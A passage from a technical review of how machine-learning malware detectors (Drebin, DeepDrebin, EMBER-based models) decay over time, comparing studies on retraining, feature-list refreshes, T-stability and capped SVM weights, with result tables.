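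Haque and colleagues' model also missed far more malware in later years, while its false alarms stayed rare. But in the *TESSERACT* data, false alarms became more common. Drebin wrongly flagged 596 apps in 2015 and 2016 and 2,605 in 2017 and 2018, although the later test set had less than twice as much goodware. Its average precision was 0.85 over the first two years and 0.75 over all four.

The decline was also uneven. Drebin's average F1 stayed at about 0.75 for the first nine months of 2015, then dropped to 0.31 in early 2017. It recovered to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 and fell to 0.14 in the fourth. A change in which malware families were circulating could explain the recovery more easily than features only losing their value over time.

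Kan and colleagues also set aside the least reliable decisions for manual review. This removed 29,391 apps from Drebin's test and 35,127 from DeepDrebin's, but AUT rose only to 0.54 for Drebin and 0.61 for DeepDrebin. Many wrong decisions evidently looked reliable, as in the two-feature example, where the detector became overconfident once U had changed.

### Tuning the share of malware in training

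Under ERM every training app counts equally. When only a tenth of the apps are malware, a detector can reach a low average loss while missing much of it. Kan and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that adjusts the mix:

1. Set aside the last four months of the training year for validation, and train on the earlier months.
2. Train one detector for each share of malware, from 5% to 95% in small steps. To raise the share, drop goodware, but keep the apps about which the detector is least certain.
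3. Compute each detector's AUT on the validation months, and discard any detector whose error rate exceeds a set limit.
4. Take the share with the best AUT and train a final detector on the whole year with that share.

The developer chooses whether AUT should measure F1, precision or recall. For F1 the algorithm chose 55% malware for Drebin and 20% for DeepDrebin. For recall it chose 95% for both. These are the results over the four test years, with the scores averaged by AUT:

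| Detector and share of malware in training | False alarms | Missed malware | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, about 10% | 3,201 | 13,251 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Drebin, 55% | 12,053 | 10,409 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Drebin, 95% | 48,891 | 5,878 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| DeepDrebin, about 10% | 4,711 | 13,180 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| DeepDrebin, 20% | 6,381 | 11,509 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
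| DeepDrebin, 95% | 86,487 | 1,844 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.30 |

With 55% malware in training, Drebin catches 2,842 more malicious apps and raises 8,852 more false alarms, about three for each extra detection. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed app does and who has to check the alarms. DeepDrebin catches 1,671 more malicious apps and raises 1,670 more false alarms, so its total number of errors hardly changes. Tuning mostly trades missed malware for false alarms, and F1 stays far below the cross-validation scores.

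Validation results also poorly predict performance in the distant future. When tuning for recall, the algorithm accepted only detectors that wrongly flagged at most 5% of the validation goodware, but the resulting version of Drebin wrongly flagged about 27% of the goodware in the test years. Tuning Drebin for precision raised its precision from 0.85 to 0.87 over the first two years but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.72 over all four. The algorithm changes only the mix of classes and does not identify unstable features, which can still look best in time-ordered validation, as U did in the worked example.

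### Windows programs and PDF files

Kan and colleagues repeated the test on two other kinds of file and found much weaker drift. For Windows they used EMBER, which contains 255,499 legitimate programs and 148,231 malicious ones from 2017 and 2018. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on the first three months and tested it on the next 21. Its AUT was 0.80, or 0.83 after tuning. The score dropped after January 2018 and then levelled off, but EMBER's creators had deliberately put harder malware into the 2018 data, so natural drift does not fully explain the drop.

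The PDF collection, Hidost, covers 14 weeks of 2012 and contains about 1.5 million harmless files and 102,234 malicious ones. A random forest trained on the first four weeks had an AUT of 0.97 over the other ten, and 0.98 after tuning.

Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows changes more slowly than Android and that the PDF format is stable. But the PDF test covers only ten weeks, which is too short to tell whether PDF files are more stable. *ADAPT* (2025) uses PDF data from the same year and attributes the weaker drift in that data to the short period. Drebin's score hardly changed during its first nine months, so a ten-week test would have shown little decay on Android either.

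The labels may partly explain the Windows result. The Windows malware in this test had at least 40 antivirus detections, whereas the Android malware needed only four, and files that nearly every engine flags are probably easier to recognise. On Android, however, when Chow and colleagues resampled the *TESSERACT* collection with a threshold of 15 instead of four, another detector's yearly AUT rose only from 0.46 to 0.50, which they did not regard as a significant change.

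*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer collection that avoids some of these problems. It contains 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. The first 52 weeks are for training and the next 12 for testing. Joyce, Zak and colleagues removed near-duplicates within each week but not between weeks, and 75 malware families appear at least ten times in the test weeks but never in training. However, half the files are malicious, which does not match the mix of apps an Android detector scans in use, and 12 weeks is too short to measure decay over several years.

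### Later criticism of the Android data

Chow and colleagues re-examined the same 259,230 apps and found problems that the three constraints do not prevent. One is that the malware and goodware come from different mixes of app markets. Google Play supplied 95% of the goodware but only 49% of the malware, while the Chinese market Anzhi supplied 3% of the goodware and 38% of the malware. Since detectors easily learn to recognise markets, Drebin's weights may partly reflect where the apps came from. If the markets' contributions changed between 2014 and 2018, some of the measured decay would come from how the apps were collected rather than from changes in malware.

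Dating the apps is another difficulty. Kan and colleagues used the date stored in each app's code. For 25,000 apps, they compared this date with the app's first appearance on VirusTotal, and the two always agreed. But Chow and colleagues found that, for Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, VirusTotal dates corresponded poorly to the dates the apps went on sale. They also drew new samples for 2014 to 2018 by the original rules, some from the archive as it stood in 2019 and some as it stood in 2025. In the 2025 samples, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already in the training data. How much malware appears to change therefore depends partly on when researchers collect it.

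To correct for these problems, Chow and colleagues built a data set for 2021 to 2023. All its apps come from Google Play and have upload dates, and an app counts as malware if at least two antivirus engines detect it. With a tenth of the apps malicious, Drebin's AUT averaged 0.43 and DeepDrebin's 0.44. On the *TESSERACT* apps, the corresponding averages were 0.72 and 0.70 when the detectors were trained on one year and tested on the next. More careful collection produced lower scores, which makes the old cross-validation results look even more optimistic. But the new set also includes malware that fewer engines recognise, so the lower scores don't show that malware now changes faster.

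Most other research has similar weaknesses. Chow and colleagues surveyed 42 Android data sets and found that 40 broke at least three of their five recommendations. Researchers had used only seven of the data sets with more than one split into earlier training data and later test data.

### Old training data or harder malware

A lower score on later apps could simply mean that later malware is harder to detect. Chow and colleagues also trained the detectors on each year in turn and tested them on the next, which makes it possible to compare old and recent training data on the same test year. In this table, the scores for 2014 training are those of Kan and colleagues, and all are yearly AUTs for F1:

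| Test year | Drebin trained on 2014 | Drebin trained on the year before | DeepDrebin trained on 2014 | DeepDrebin trained on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.82 |

For 2015, the two studies used the same training year and got nearly the same results, so their numbers are comparable. The malware of 2018 was not especially hard to detect, since detectors trained on 2017 did better on it than any detector in the table did on an earlier year. Detectors trained on 2014 did about half as well on the 2018 malware. The results for 2017 are low with either kind of training, so some years seem to be harder than others.

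Frequent retraining closes most of the gap. When Kan and colleagues added every month's apps to the training set, with their labels, AUT over the four years rose to 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin. Labelling about 40 apps a month that the detectors were unsure about, 1% of the total, raised AUT to 0.63 and 0.65. The retrained detectors still used the 10,000 features chosen from 2014 apps, so those features could separate much of the later malware from goodware, but only after the weights learned in 2014 were updated.

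Those weights could have failed for two reasons. A feature with a large weight may have stopped indicating malware, as the ERM explanation predicts. Or a new family may be recognisable by features that had little weight in 2014 because no similar malware existed yet. Retraining would help in both cases, and a fall in F1 does not distinguish between them.

A detector trained on a different kind of feature also did worse on later apps, so the kind of strings that Drebin collects cannot be the only cause. Kamol and colleagues ran apps in an isolated test environment, recorded the apps' behaviour, and trained a linear support vector machine on those records. Its F1 fell from 0.77 on apps from the training period to 0.40 on later apps and 0.29 on the latest.

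In Pendlebury and colleagues' two test years, the neural detector held up better than Drebin, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.58. They suggested that Drebin decayed because linear support vector machines tend to put too much weight on a few features, which may become obsolete. With two more years of data, the neural detector's overall lead disappeared, and it beat Drebin only in 2016. Kan and colleagues recommend explanation methods for finding out why the scores change, but *TESSERACT* does not trace the errors to particular features.

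## Retraining on a fixed list of features, 2015 to 2021

A Drebin-style detector can use only the strings on its list, and the list dates from training. Newer malware might evade detection simply because the strings that would identify it aren't on the list. That would be a different fault from the one in the ERM explanation, where the strings on the list no longer indicate what they used to. Kan and colleagues retrained their detectors every month using the 2014 list, and the scores still recovered, but this doesn't show whether a newer list would have done even better.

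*Is It Overkill?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison. It distinguishes data-space drift, a change in the distribution of a fixed set of features, from feature-space drift, a change in the set itself as new programs bring strings that no earlier program contained. Its example is a ransomware detector that measures how often a program writes to files and how complex its call structure is. Retraining on the same two measurements can account for newer ransomware that writes to files ten times as often, but the detector needs another feature to record directly that newer ransomware uses an unfamiliar cryptography library.

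### Three detectors over 84 months

The Android data consist of about 32,000 malicious and 279,000 legitimate apps from January 2015 to December 2021. Chen and colleagues labelled them by the same VirusTotal thresholds as *TESSERACT*. A linear support vector machine first selected the 20,000 features with the most weight, and a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units then learned from those features. The three detectors differed only in what they were allowed to update:

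| Detector | Training apps | Feature list |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | January to March 2015 | chosen from January to March 2015 |
| Retrained, fixed list | the latest three months, every month | chosen from January to March 2015 |
| Retrained, refreshed list | the latest three months, every month | chosen again every month from the same three months |

Each test used apps from the month after the training window, so no detector learned from future apps. Because every app in the window had a label, the results are an upper bound on what retraining can achieve when labels are scarce.

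The F1 of the detector that was never retrained fell over the years. Both retrained detectors' F1 stayed high, and their monthly curves almost coincide. In the later years, the detector retrained on the fixed list did slightly better. Chen and colleagues suggest that frequently refreshing the list brings in features that are useful for only a few months.

Chen and colleagues then looked for conditions under which a newer list would matter. They cut the training data to a half or a quarter, which might have made the detector more dependent on a good list, but the curves for the older and newer lists stayed close together. The same was true with lists of 10,000 and 50,000 features, with a linear support vector machine, and with SecSVM, a variant that spreads its weight more evenly over the features. Because these results are presented as curves, readers could miss a difference of a point or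 two.

The design also puts a refreshed list at a disadvantage. The collection averages about 380 malicious apps a month, so each list of 20,000 features is based on roughly 1,100 malicious apps, and some strings will be included by chance. A list chosen from a longer period might do better than either list in the experiment.

Other teams have found similar benefits from retraining. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, kept a fixed list of 10,000 Drebin features and tested on ten quarters of Android apps from 2020 to mid-2022. Quarterly retraining with full labels raised the average F1 of a linear support vector machine from 0.80 to 0.85, and that of a random forest from 0.78 to 0.86. Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models*, maintained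 the performance of Drebin and two other detectors by retraining, but they extracted the features again each time, so their results do not separate the effect of new weights from that of a new feature list. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), models retrained only after a statistical test signalled drift were slightly less accurate than models retrained on a schedule, but much more accurate than models that were never retrained.

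### What was left of the list by 2021

The fixed-list detector performed about as well as the one with an up-to-date list, even though many new features had appeared and most of the original ones had fallen out of use. The apps from the first three months contained about 100,000 distinct strings, and by the end of 2021 the total had reached 3.6 million. In the last three-month window, only about 2,100 of the original list's 20,000 features occurred in any app, so the fixed-list detector was working with roughly a tenth of its inputs.

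In that last window, the refreshed list shared only 644 features with the original. It left out another 1,495 of the original features that were still in use, and it added 19,356. The added features had an average weight of 0.0104, compared with 0.0008 for those they replaced. They scored much higher on the selection method's measure, but the detector that used them did not perform any better.

The old and new strings may carry the same information, which is the obvious explanation. Chen and colleagues reject one version of this because the average correlation between displaced and new features was only 0.0024. But that average covers about 29 million pairs, and it would be only about 0.00005 if every displaced feature had an exact duplicate among the new ones and no correlation with the rest. A tiny average therefore can't rule out redundancy. It also doesn't test whether several old features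 together could replace a new one.

The surviving features had been somewhat more important at the start, with an average importance score of 0.054, against 0.032 for those that disappeared. However, the scores within each group varied by more than that difference (the standard deviations were 0.075 and 0.060). Many features with high scores in early 2015 were gone by 2021, so a high score was at best a weak sign that a feature would last.

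This suggests how the detector that was not retrained may have failed. Malware without the old strings gets a lower score, even if no feature has become misleading. Retraining can shift the weight to the strings still in use. Under ERM, those strings may have received little weight in 2015 because the strings that later went out of use also helped identify malware, although Chen and colleagues did not trace individual weights in this way.

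### Windows programs and the break of 2018

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on EMBER, the collection of Windows programs, using about 800,000 malicious and 700,000 legitimate files from 2017 and 2018. Some of EMBER's features are defined in advance, such as a file's size. Others depend on strings found in the files, such as the names of imported functions, and only these can undergo feature-space drift. A hashing method condenses each set of strings into a short, fixed-length vector, so that similar sets have similar vectors. The detector was an ensemble of decision trees.

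As on Android, refreshing the list of strings made almost no difference to a detector that was retrained every month, even though the number of distinct strings in the files rose from 4.4 million in the first three months to 20.7 million over the two years. With the fixed list, F1 was still 0.93 in the final month. To check that the predefined features were not hiding an effect, Chen and colleagues also trained detectors on the string features alone. Scores were slightly lower, but the curves for the fixed and refreshed lists still overlapped.

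Without retraining, the Windows detector's F1 fell abruptly by 17% at the start of 2018 and stayed low. EMBER's creators had deliberately chosen harder files for 2018. In its documentation, Elastic, which hosts the data, warns researchers who combine the 2017 and 2018 data about this inconsistency. Phil Roth, of the company that released the collection, told the security conference CAMLIS (2019) that the new selection process also removed extreme outliers and reduced duplication. The abstract of his talk mentions "potential dangers" in combining the two years.

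At least part of the drop therefore comes from how the collection was assembled. Chen and colleagues mention the harder malware, but they also attribute the drop to a burst of new strings in early 2018. That explanation fits badly with their main finding that a detector limited to the old strings recovered as well as one that received the new ones. The change in selection could also have caused the burst, because files that duplicate each other less tend to contain more distinct strings. Retraining helped in either case, since new weights can fit even an artificial change in the data.

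The same break affects other results on EMBER. Minnei, Manca and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.66 for a random forest trained on the first month alone and 0.91 with full monthly retraining, and note the discontinuity between the two years. Windows detectors can decay much less on other data. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a tree-based detector trained on three months of BODMAS, another Windows collection, and tested on the rest of a 14-month period. In every test month, a randomly chosen malicious file had at least a 99.86% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. In the last two months, the detector caught 96.2% of the malware, compared with 99.5% for one retrained monthly.

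### What retraining repairs

On Android, at least, the old features still carried enough information to separate the two classes, so the errors came largely from the weights. The same is true of the two-feature example. If the developer retrains on apps from 2015 with the same two features, the weight of U falls from 2.20 to 0.41, while that of S stays at 1.39. The detector now follows S whenever the two disagree, and its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

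Retraining is also ERM, since it minimises the same average loss over a more recent set of apps. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that ERM fails to find good weights for the period it is trained on, but those weights don't stay good for later apps. Reliance on unstable features would explain this, though there are other possible explanations.

Data-space drift includes changes in which kinds of app are common and changes in what a feature indicates about the label. Retraining corrects for both. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) studied an Android collection covering 2014 to 2018 and attributed most of the performance drop to the rise of two malware families. A changing mix of malware may also account for part of the drift that Chen and colleagues measured.

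Minnei, Manca and colleagues come closer to measuring the features' links with the label. They test whether each feature is significantly associated with malware or goodware, first in the current training data and then in the next batch of apps. A feature scores +1 if it is associated with the same class both times, −1 if the class changes or the association is significant in only one set, and 0 if it is significant in neither. The stability score is the average over all features. Across several retraining schemes, its correlation with F1 was 0.58 on Android and 0.72 on EMBER.

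Those correlations support the view that detectors do worse when associations break down, but they partly reflect differences between retraining schemes, since never retraining tends to give both a low stability score and a low F1. The stability score can also fall because the next batch is too small for a real association to reach significance. It can also miss the kind of decay in the worked example. U still indicates the correct class for 60% of apps in 2015, so with enough apps it would count as stable, even though relying on it by then lowers the detector's accuracy by 20 points.

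The reverse of Chen and colleagues' experiment would be to update the list but not the weights. The LAMDA tests come close to this, because Haque and colleagues used training apps from every year of the collection to reduce 9.69 million strings to a list of 4,561. Their linear support vector machine, trained only on apps from 2013 and 2014, still fell from an F1 of 0.95 to 0.53 in 2016–17 and 0.42 from 2018 onwards. This is to be expected, because a detector can't learn a useful weight for a listed string until it is trained on apps that contain it.

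Monthly retraining on a fixed list of features could succeed even if no single set of weights would have worked from 2015 to 2021. Suppose a single feature matches the label 90% of the time for three years and only 10% of the time for the next three. A detector retrained every month would be right about 90% of the time, except for a short period after the change, while any fixed rule based on that feature would average 50%. The fixed list's success is consistent with this extreme case, and equally with one in which some of the 2,100 surviving features kept the same relationship to the label for seven years. Telling the two cases apart would require looking for weights that work in every period, but Chen and colleagues fitted new ones each month.

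### When a new list helps

Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2022), in *Fast & Furious*, recommend updating the features along with the classifier. They treated apps as a continuous stream and, when they detected drift, compared updating the classifier with recent apps to rebuilding both the classifier and its vocabulary from them. On about 284,000 AndroZoo apps, rebuilding raised the F1 of one random forest from 0.66 to 0.75. But rebuilding helped in only four of the eight combinations of classifier and drift test on that collection. It hurt in the rest, lowering F1 from 0.72 to 0.67 in the worst case.

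Even the large gain may not come from the vocabulary, because rebuilding also discards what the classifier learned from older apps, which could help by itself. The vocabulary also held only 100 terms for each of eight kinds of text, and its first version came from a single month. A list that short is more likely to become inadequate than one with 20,000 entries.

Chen and colleagues did find that new features seemed to matter in one case, when a detector learned from labels it had generated itself. They tested DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector made of five linear models that vote. It updates itself as apps arrive, adding any unfamiliar features. After its initial training it needs no outside labels, because models that still appear reliable supply "pseudo-labels" for correcting the others. Chen and colleagues ran it on apps from 2015 and 2016, with and without the ability to add features.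 With true labels, F1 was above 0.8 and the two versions hardly differed. With pseudo-labels, F1 was only about 0.6 to 0.7, and the version that could add features did better.

They regard this as a lead for further research, and it covers only one detector over two years. Pseudo-labels are also an unusual kind of noise because the detector trains on its own mistakes, so an error about one kind of app can reinforce itself. Antivirus engines also make labelling errors, but those errors do not come from the detector under test, and new features may help less against them.

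## The unstable weights of a linear detector

Monthly retraining worked with the old features because it replaced the weights, so some of the original weights must have stopped suiting the newer apps. Drebin only adds up weights, so we can look for these directly. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) did this in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, using the 116,993 legitimate and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016 that Pendlebury and colleagues had collected. They trained Drebin on the 2014 apps, which contained 465,608 distinct features, and tested it on each month of the next two years.

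### The average malware score as a weighted sum

An app's score is the sum of the weights of its features plus a constant *b*, which places the decision threshold at zero. Averaging the score over all the malware from one month multiplies each weight by the share of that malware containing the feature:

average malware score in month *t* = *b* + Σ *w*ⱼ × *p*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* and *p*ⱼ(*t*) is the share of month *t*'s malware that contains it. Training fixes *b* and the weights, so afterwards the average can move only if the shares do. If each share changes by *m*ⱼ per month, the average score changes by

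Σ *w*ⱼ × *m*ⱼ per month.

Angioni and colleagues call *w*ⱼ × *m*ⱼ the feature's T-stability (temporal feature stability). To estimate *m*ⱼ, they compute the feature's share in each month, fit a straight line through the monthly values and take its slope. A negative T-stability means that the feature lowers the average malware score over time, towards the threshold. T-stability is zero for a feature with no weight, even if it disappears from malware, and for a heavily weighted feature whose share holds steady.

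In the two-feature example, the measure correctly identifies U as the unstable feature before 2015 begins. With U coded as +1 or −1, its average value among malware falls from 0.90 in early 2014 to 0.70 in late 2014. Its weight is 2.20, so its T-stability is 2.20 × (−0.20) = −0.44 per half-year, while that of S is zero. But the average score is only a rough guide to detection. In 2015 it is still 1.27, well above the threshold, although the detector misses 40% of the malware.

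### Fading signs of malware and spreading signs of goodware

Angioni and colleagues took the slopes from the malware in the training year. One of the most negative products belongs to `PACKAGE_ADDED`, a message that Android broadcasts when the user installs another app. Drebin treats listening for it as a sign of malware, with a weight of 0.703, but the share of malware that did so fell by 3.2 percentage points a month:

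0.703 × (−0.032) ≈ −0.022

The address `www.google.com` has almost the same effect for the opposite reason. Drebin counts it as a sign of goodware, with a weight of −0.437, and the share of malware containing it rose by 4.9 points a month:

−0.437 × 0.049 ≈ −0.021

These are 12 of the 20 unstable features that Angioni and colleagues list:

| Feature | What it is | Weight | Change in share of malware, points per month | T-stability |
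|---|---|---|---|---|
| `PACKAGE_ADDED` | message after an app is installed | 0.703 | −3.2 | −0.0224 |
| `USER_PRESENT` | message after the user unlocks the phone | 0.803 | −2.6 | −0.0212 |
| `CREATE_SHORTCUT` | request to create a shortcut | 0.748 | −1.7 | −0.0125 |
| `com_feiwoone_coverscreen_SA` | name of a screen in the app | 1.142 | −0.9 | −0.0100 |
| `Cipher(DES)` | call to an old encryption method | 0.489 | −1.8 | −0.0089 |
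| `MOUNT_UNMOUNT_FILESYSTEMS` | permission to attach and detach storage | 0.296 | −1.5 | −0.0045 |
| `www.google.com` | web address | −0.437 | +4.9 | −0.0213 |
| `VIEW` | request to display something, such as a web page | −0.462 | +2.2 | −0.0102 |
| `graph.facebook.com` | web address | −0.597 | +1.5 | −0.0088 |
| RevMob full-screen activity | advertising screen | −0.349 | +1.8 | −0.0062 |
| `i.ytimg.com` | address for YouTube images | −0.319 | +1.6 | −0.0052 |
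| `openInputStream` | call that opens data for reading | −0.302 | +1.2 | −0.0037 |

The six features with positive weights are signs of malware that were becoming less common in malware, and the six with negative weights are signs of goodware that were becoming more common in malware. Together, the 20 listed features would lower the average malware score by 0.17 a month if their trends continued and nothing else changed. Over ten months the drop would be 1.7, enough to take an app from a score of 1, where the hinge loss reaches zero, to well below the threshold.

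Angioni and colleagues suggest that malware authors were adding harmless-looking features and dropping suspicious ones to avoid detection. The frequencies fit that account, but they would look the same if malware authors had switched advertising libraries or stopped using an outdated cipher. They would also look similar if the mix of malware families or app markets had shifted. Chow and colleagues found that the mix of app markets is uneven in this collection.

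### The fall in the average score

During the test years, the average score of goodware stayed negative and almost constant, while the average for malware drifted down and crossed the threshold after about ten months. This matches the timing of the drop in Drebin's F1 that Kan and colleagues measured. The drift also explains why most of the damage came from missed malware rather than false alarms.

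When Angioni and colleagues ranked the features by T-stability, about 100 of the 465,608 had clearly negative values, and the rest were close to zero. They conclude that these 100, about one feature in every 4,700, cause most of the decay.

The ranking doesn't quite establish this, because the slopes come from 2014 and the decay happened in 2015 and 2016. Within the training year, the sum of all the products equals the slope of a line through the monthly average scores of the training malware. Training pushes those scores above the threshold in every month, so positive products from other features probably offset much of the decline from the 100 features. T-stability therefore identifies the features that would lower the score if their 2014 trends continued. Measuring how much each one did lower it would require slopes calculated from the malware of the test years.

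### What T-stability leaves out

The straight lines can't hold for long. At 4.9 points a month, the share of malware containing `www.google.com` rose by about 54 points between January and December 2014. That left at most about 46 points before every malicious app contained the address, so the trend had to end within roughly nine months. A sum of straight lines is also a straight line, but Drebin's detection rate fell until spring 2016 and then partly recovered. A feature that was steady throughout 2014 gets a T-stability of zero even if it vanishes the following year.

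The slopes are less reliable because the number of malicious apps varies widely from month to month. The training data contain 1,072 from July 2014 but only 145 from November and 147 from December. Each month counts as one point in the fit, and the months at either end of a line affect its slope most. A malware family that happened to be common in those last two months could therefore change the ranking noticeably.

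T-stability also does not account for goodware. Suppose a feature occurs in 60% of malware and 6% of goodware, and both shares later fall by two thirds, to 20% and 2%. If malware is as common overall as before, an app with the feature is still equally likely to be malware. T-stability is nevertheless negative, because the feature now identifies fewer malicious apps and the average malware score falls. T-stability would have the same value if the share in goodware stayed at 6%, although the feature would then be weaker evidence of malware.

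`PACKAGE_ADDED` and `USER_PRESENT` may be features of the first kind. Zheng and colleagues regard both as lasting signs of adware, because an app that pushes advertisements has to detect when the user is active or has installed something. Angioni and colleagues rank both among the most unstable features. Both judgements can be right if adware kept using these messages while adware became a smaller share of malware. A detector that ignored the messages would then lose useful evidence.

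Individual weights are hard to interpret when features occur together. Four of the 20 listed features are screens with some form of "feiwo" in their names, which suggests related code. Three have positive weights, of up to 1.142, but `com_feiwo_view_IA` has a weight of −0.348. If apps often contain several of these screens, the negative weight may correct a total that the others made too large, so it needn't mean the screen is typical of goodware. A different penalty on large weights could divide the total differently and change the ranking. Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that T-stability depends on the classifier and data set.

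The measure treats features one at a time, so it can't detect a combination that remains a reliable sign of malware while its parts become more or less common. A neural network can use such combinations, and therefore has no single weight per feature to multiply by the slope. Finding out what it relies on requires an attribution method.

### Capping the weights

Angioni and colleagues then used the ranking to train a detector called SVM-CB, for "SVM with custom bounds":

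1. Train an ordinary support vector machine on the 2014 apps and compute the T-stability of every feature.
2. Select the 100 features with the most negative values.
3. Train a new detector by gradient descent, starting with all weights at zero. After each of 2,000 steps, cut back any of the 100 weights that has grown beyond a fixed cap.

The cap applies in both directions, so it limits signs of goodware as well as signs of malware. It leaves the capped features some influence, which removing them would not. Retraining lets the other 465,508 weights adjust to the caps, whereas trimming the old weights would leave the others unchanged. Angioni and colleagues tried a loose cap of 0.8 and a tight one of 0.2.

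In the two-feature example, if the developer caps U's weight at 0.8 and retrains on the 2014 data, the best weight for S is about 1.15. The detector then follows S whenever the two features disagree, so it scores 80% in both years. That is ten points lower than without the cap in 2014, but twenty points higher in 2015.

The real results followed a similar pattern. In January 2015, plain Drebin caught 76.4% of the malware, the version with the loose cap caught 69.4%, and the version with the tight cap also caught less than 70%. Drebin's rate had dropped to 28.8% by April 2016 and recovered to 45.3% in September. The rate with the tight cap mostly stayed between 50% and 60%, while the rate with the loose cap declined faster than that but more slowly than Drebin's.

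In October 2016 the rate was 43.2% with the loose cap and 35.8% with the tight cap. That month had only 81 malicious apps, so the difference is six apps, which is weak evidence about which cap is better. Angioni and colleagues left out November and December, which had 23 and 8 malicious apps.

A detector can also catch more malware by flagging more apps of every kind. To check for this, Angioni and colleagues compared how well the detectors separate malware from goodware when they may wrongly flag at most 5% of the goodware. Drebin again started ahead and fell behind both capped versions around the tenth month.

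Part of the improvement may not come from the caps. The formula for training SVM-CB lacks a standard support vector machine's penalty on large weights, and training stops after a fixed number of steps. The evaluation doesn't include a detector trained in exactly this way but without caps. This omission matters most for the loose cap, because only two of the 20 listed features had weights above 0.8 in plain Drebin, and one of those was 0.803. Since the loose cap barely affects the listed weights, it is unlikely to explain a seven-point drop in the first month unless many of the other 80 weights were much larger.

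### Eleven years of later apps

Zheng and colleagues tested the method over a much longer period. They trained plain Drebin and a version with capped weights on apps from 2014, then computed an AUT for each year through 2025. They do not state which cap they used or how many features it covered.

| Test year | Plain Drebin | Drebin with capped weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.858 | 0.824 | −0.034 |
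| 2016 | 0.811 | 0.782 | −0.029 |
| 2017 | 0.750 | 0.717 | −0.033 |
| 2018 | 0.724 | 0.718 | −0.006 |
| 2019 | 0.700 | 0.726 | +0.026 |
| 2020 | 0.665 | 0.723 | +0.058 |
| 2021 | 0.645 | 0.716 | +0.071 |
| 2022 | 0.616 | 0.687 | +0.071 |
| 2023 | 0.610 | 0.662 | +0.052 |
| 2024 | 0.601 | 0.645 | +0.044 |
| 2025 | 0.595 | 0.636 | +0.041 |

Capping lowered the score in the first four years and raised it in the other seven. The capped detector hardly declined from 2017 to 2021, while plain Drebin lost more than 0.1. From 2019 on, the capped detector also scored higher than an ordinary DeepDrebin trained on the same apps. In 2022, for example, it scored 0.687 and DeepDrebin scored 0.661. The 2025 result is less certain than the others because that year's data contain only 116 malicious apps.

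The early loss occurs because the capped features were still useful in 2015. An unstable feature often gets a large weight because it separates the classes well, and it may keep doing so for years, during which capping its weight discards good evidence. Zheng and colleagues similarly criticise the method for putting stability ahead of the ability to tell the classes apart, and for not strengthening features that have both. They also object to its assumption that features follow steady trends.

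Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how long the detector will run without retraining. If every year counts equally, the early losses outweigh the later gains until 2021, the seventh year of use. A developer who retrained annually would take the loss of about 0.03 without getting the later gains.

The original experiment suggested a much earlier benefit, after about ten months. Zheng and colleagues used a different selection of apps and perhaps different caps. Their scores also account for false alarms, which detection rates alone do not. The two studies agree that capping reduces performance at first and slows the later decline, but they disagree on when it starts to help.

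The slower decline is stronger evidence for the ERM explanation than the success of retraining, because the capped detector was trained only on apps from 2014 or earlier. The dates of those apps, which ERM does not use, were enough to identify weights that would later hurt the detector's performance. The missing comparison weakens this conclusion, however, because some of the benefit could come from smaller weights in general.

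A 2025 competition gives a further reason for doubt. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues ran it, and two of them had also worked on SVM-CB. To test natural drift, they trained the detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on four sets of 25,000 apps from 2020 to 2022. *DeepTrust* (2025), which describes one of the entries, reports that plain Drebin had the highest AUT of all the detectors, at 0.793. SecSVM, the variant that spreads its weight more evenly, reached 0.771, and SVM-CB reached about 0.76 with either cap.

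Plain Drebin's lead over three years is unsurprising, because capping took more than four years to help in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. The two caps scored almost the same before rounding, 0.7594 for the loose cap and 0.7597 for the tight one, although the tight cap allows only a quarter of the weight. If the caps had caused SVM-CB's deficit of 0.033, tightening them that much should have changed the score, so the different training procedure is a more likely cause.

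## What happens when volatile features are removed

Deleting whole groups of features that change quickly is a blunter remedy than capping individual weights. In *Data Drift in Android Malware Detection*, Minnei and colleagues tried this on 137,500 apps, a tenth of them malware, from ELSA, a European research project that hosts an Android malware detection competition. They trained Drebin's linear support vector machine on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, used the first quarter of 2020 to decide which features to delete, and tested on the next nine quarters, to mid-2022.

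### How many features are new

To see how fast each group of features changes, Minnei and colleagues compare the distinct features in a later set of apps with those in an earlier set:

Diff = (number of features in the later set but not the earlier one) / (number of features in the later set)

Suppose the earlier apps contain the features `INTERNET`, `SEND_SMS`, `GameActivity` and `AdService`, and the later apps contain `INTERNET`, `SEND_SMS`, `AdService`, `PayActivity` and `LoginActivity`. Two of the five later features are new, so Diff is 40%. Diff is not affected by the fact that `GameActivity` disappeared.

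These are the results for the first quarter of 2020, compared with the three training years:

| Feature group | Who defines the features | Distinct features | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities (an app's screens) | developers | 13,370 | 60% |
| Services | developers | 2,249 | 54% |
| Broadcast receivers | developers | 1,351 | 52% |
| Content providers | developers | 903 | 47% |
| Filtered intents | Android and developers | 1,704 | 46% |
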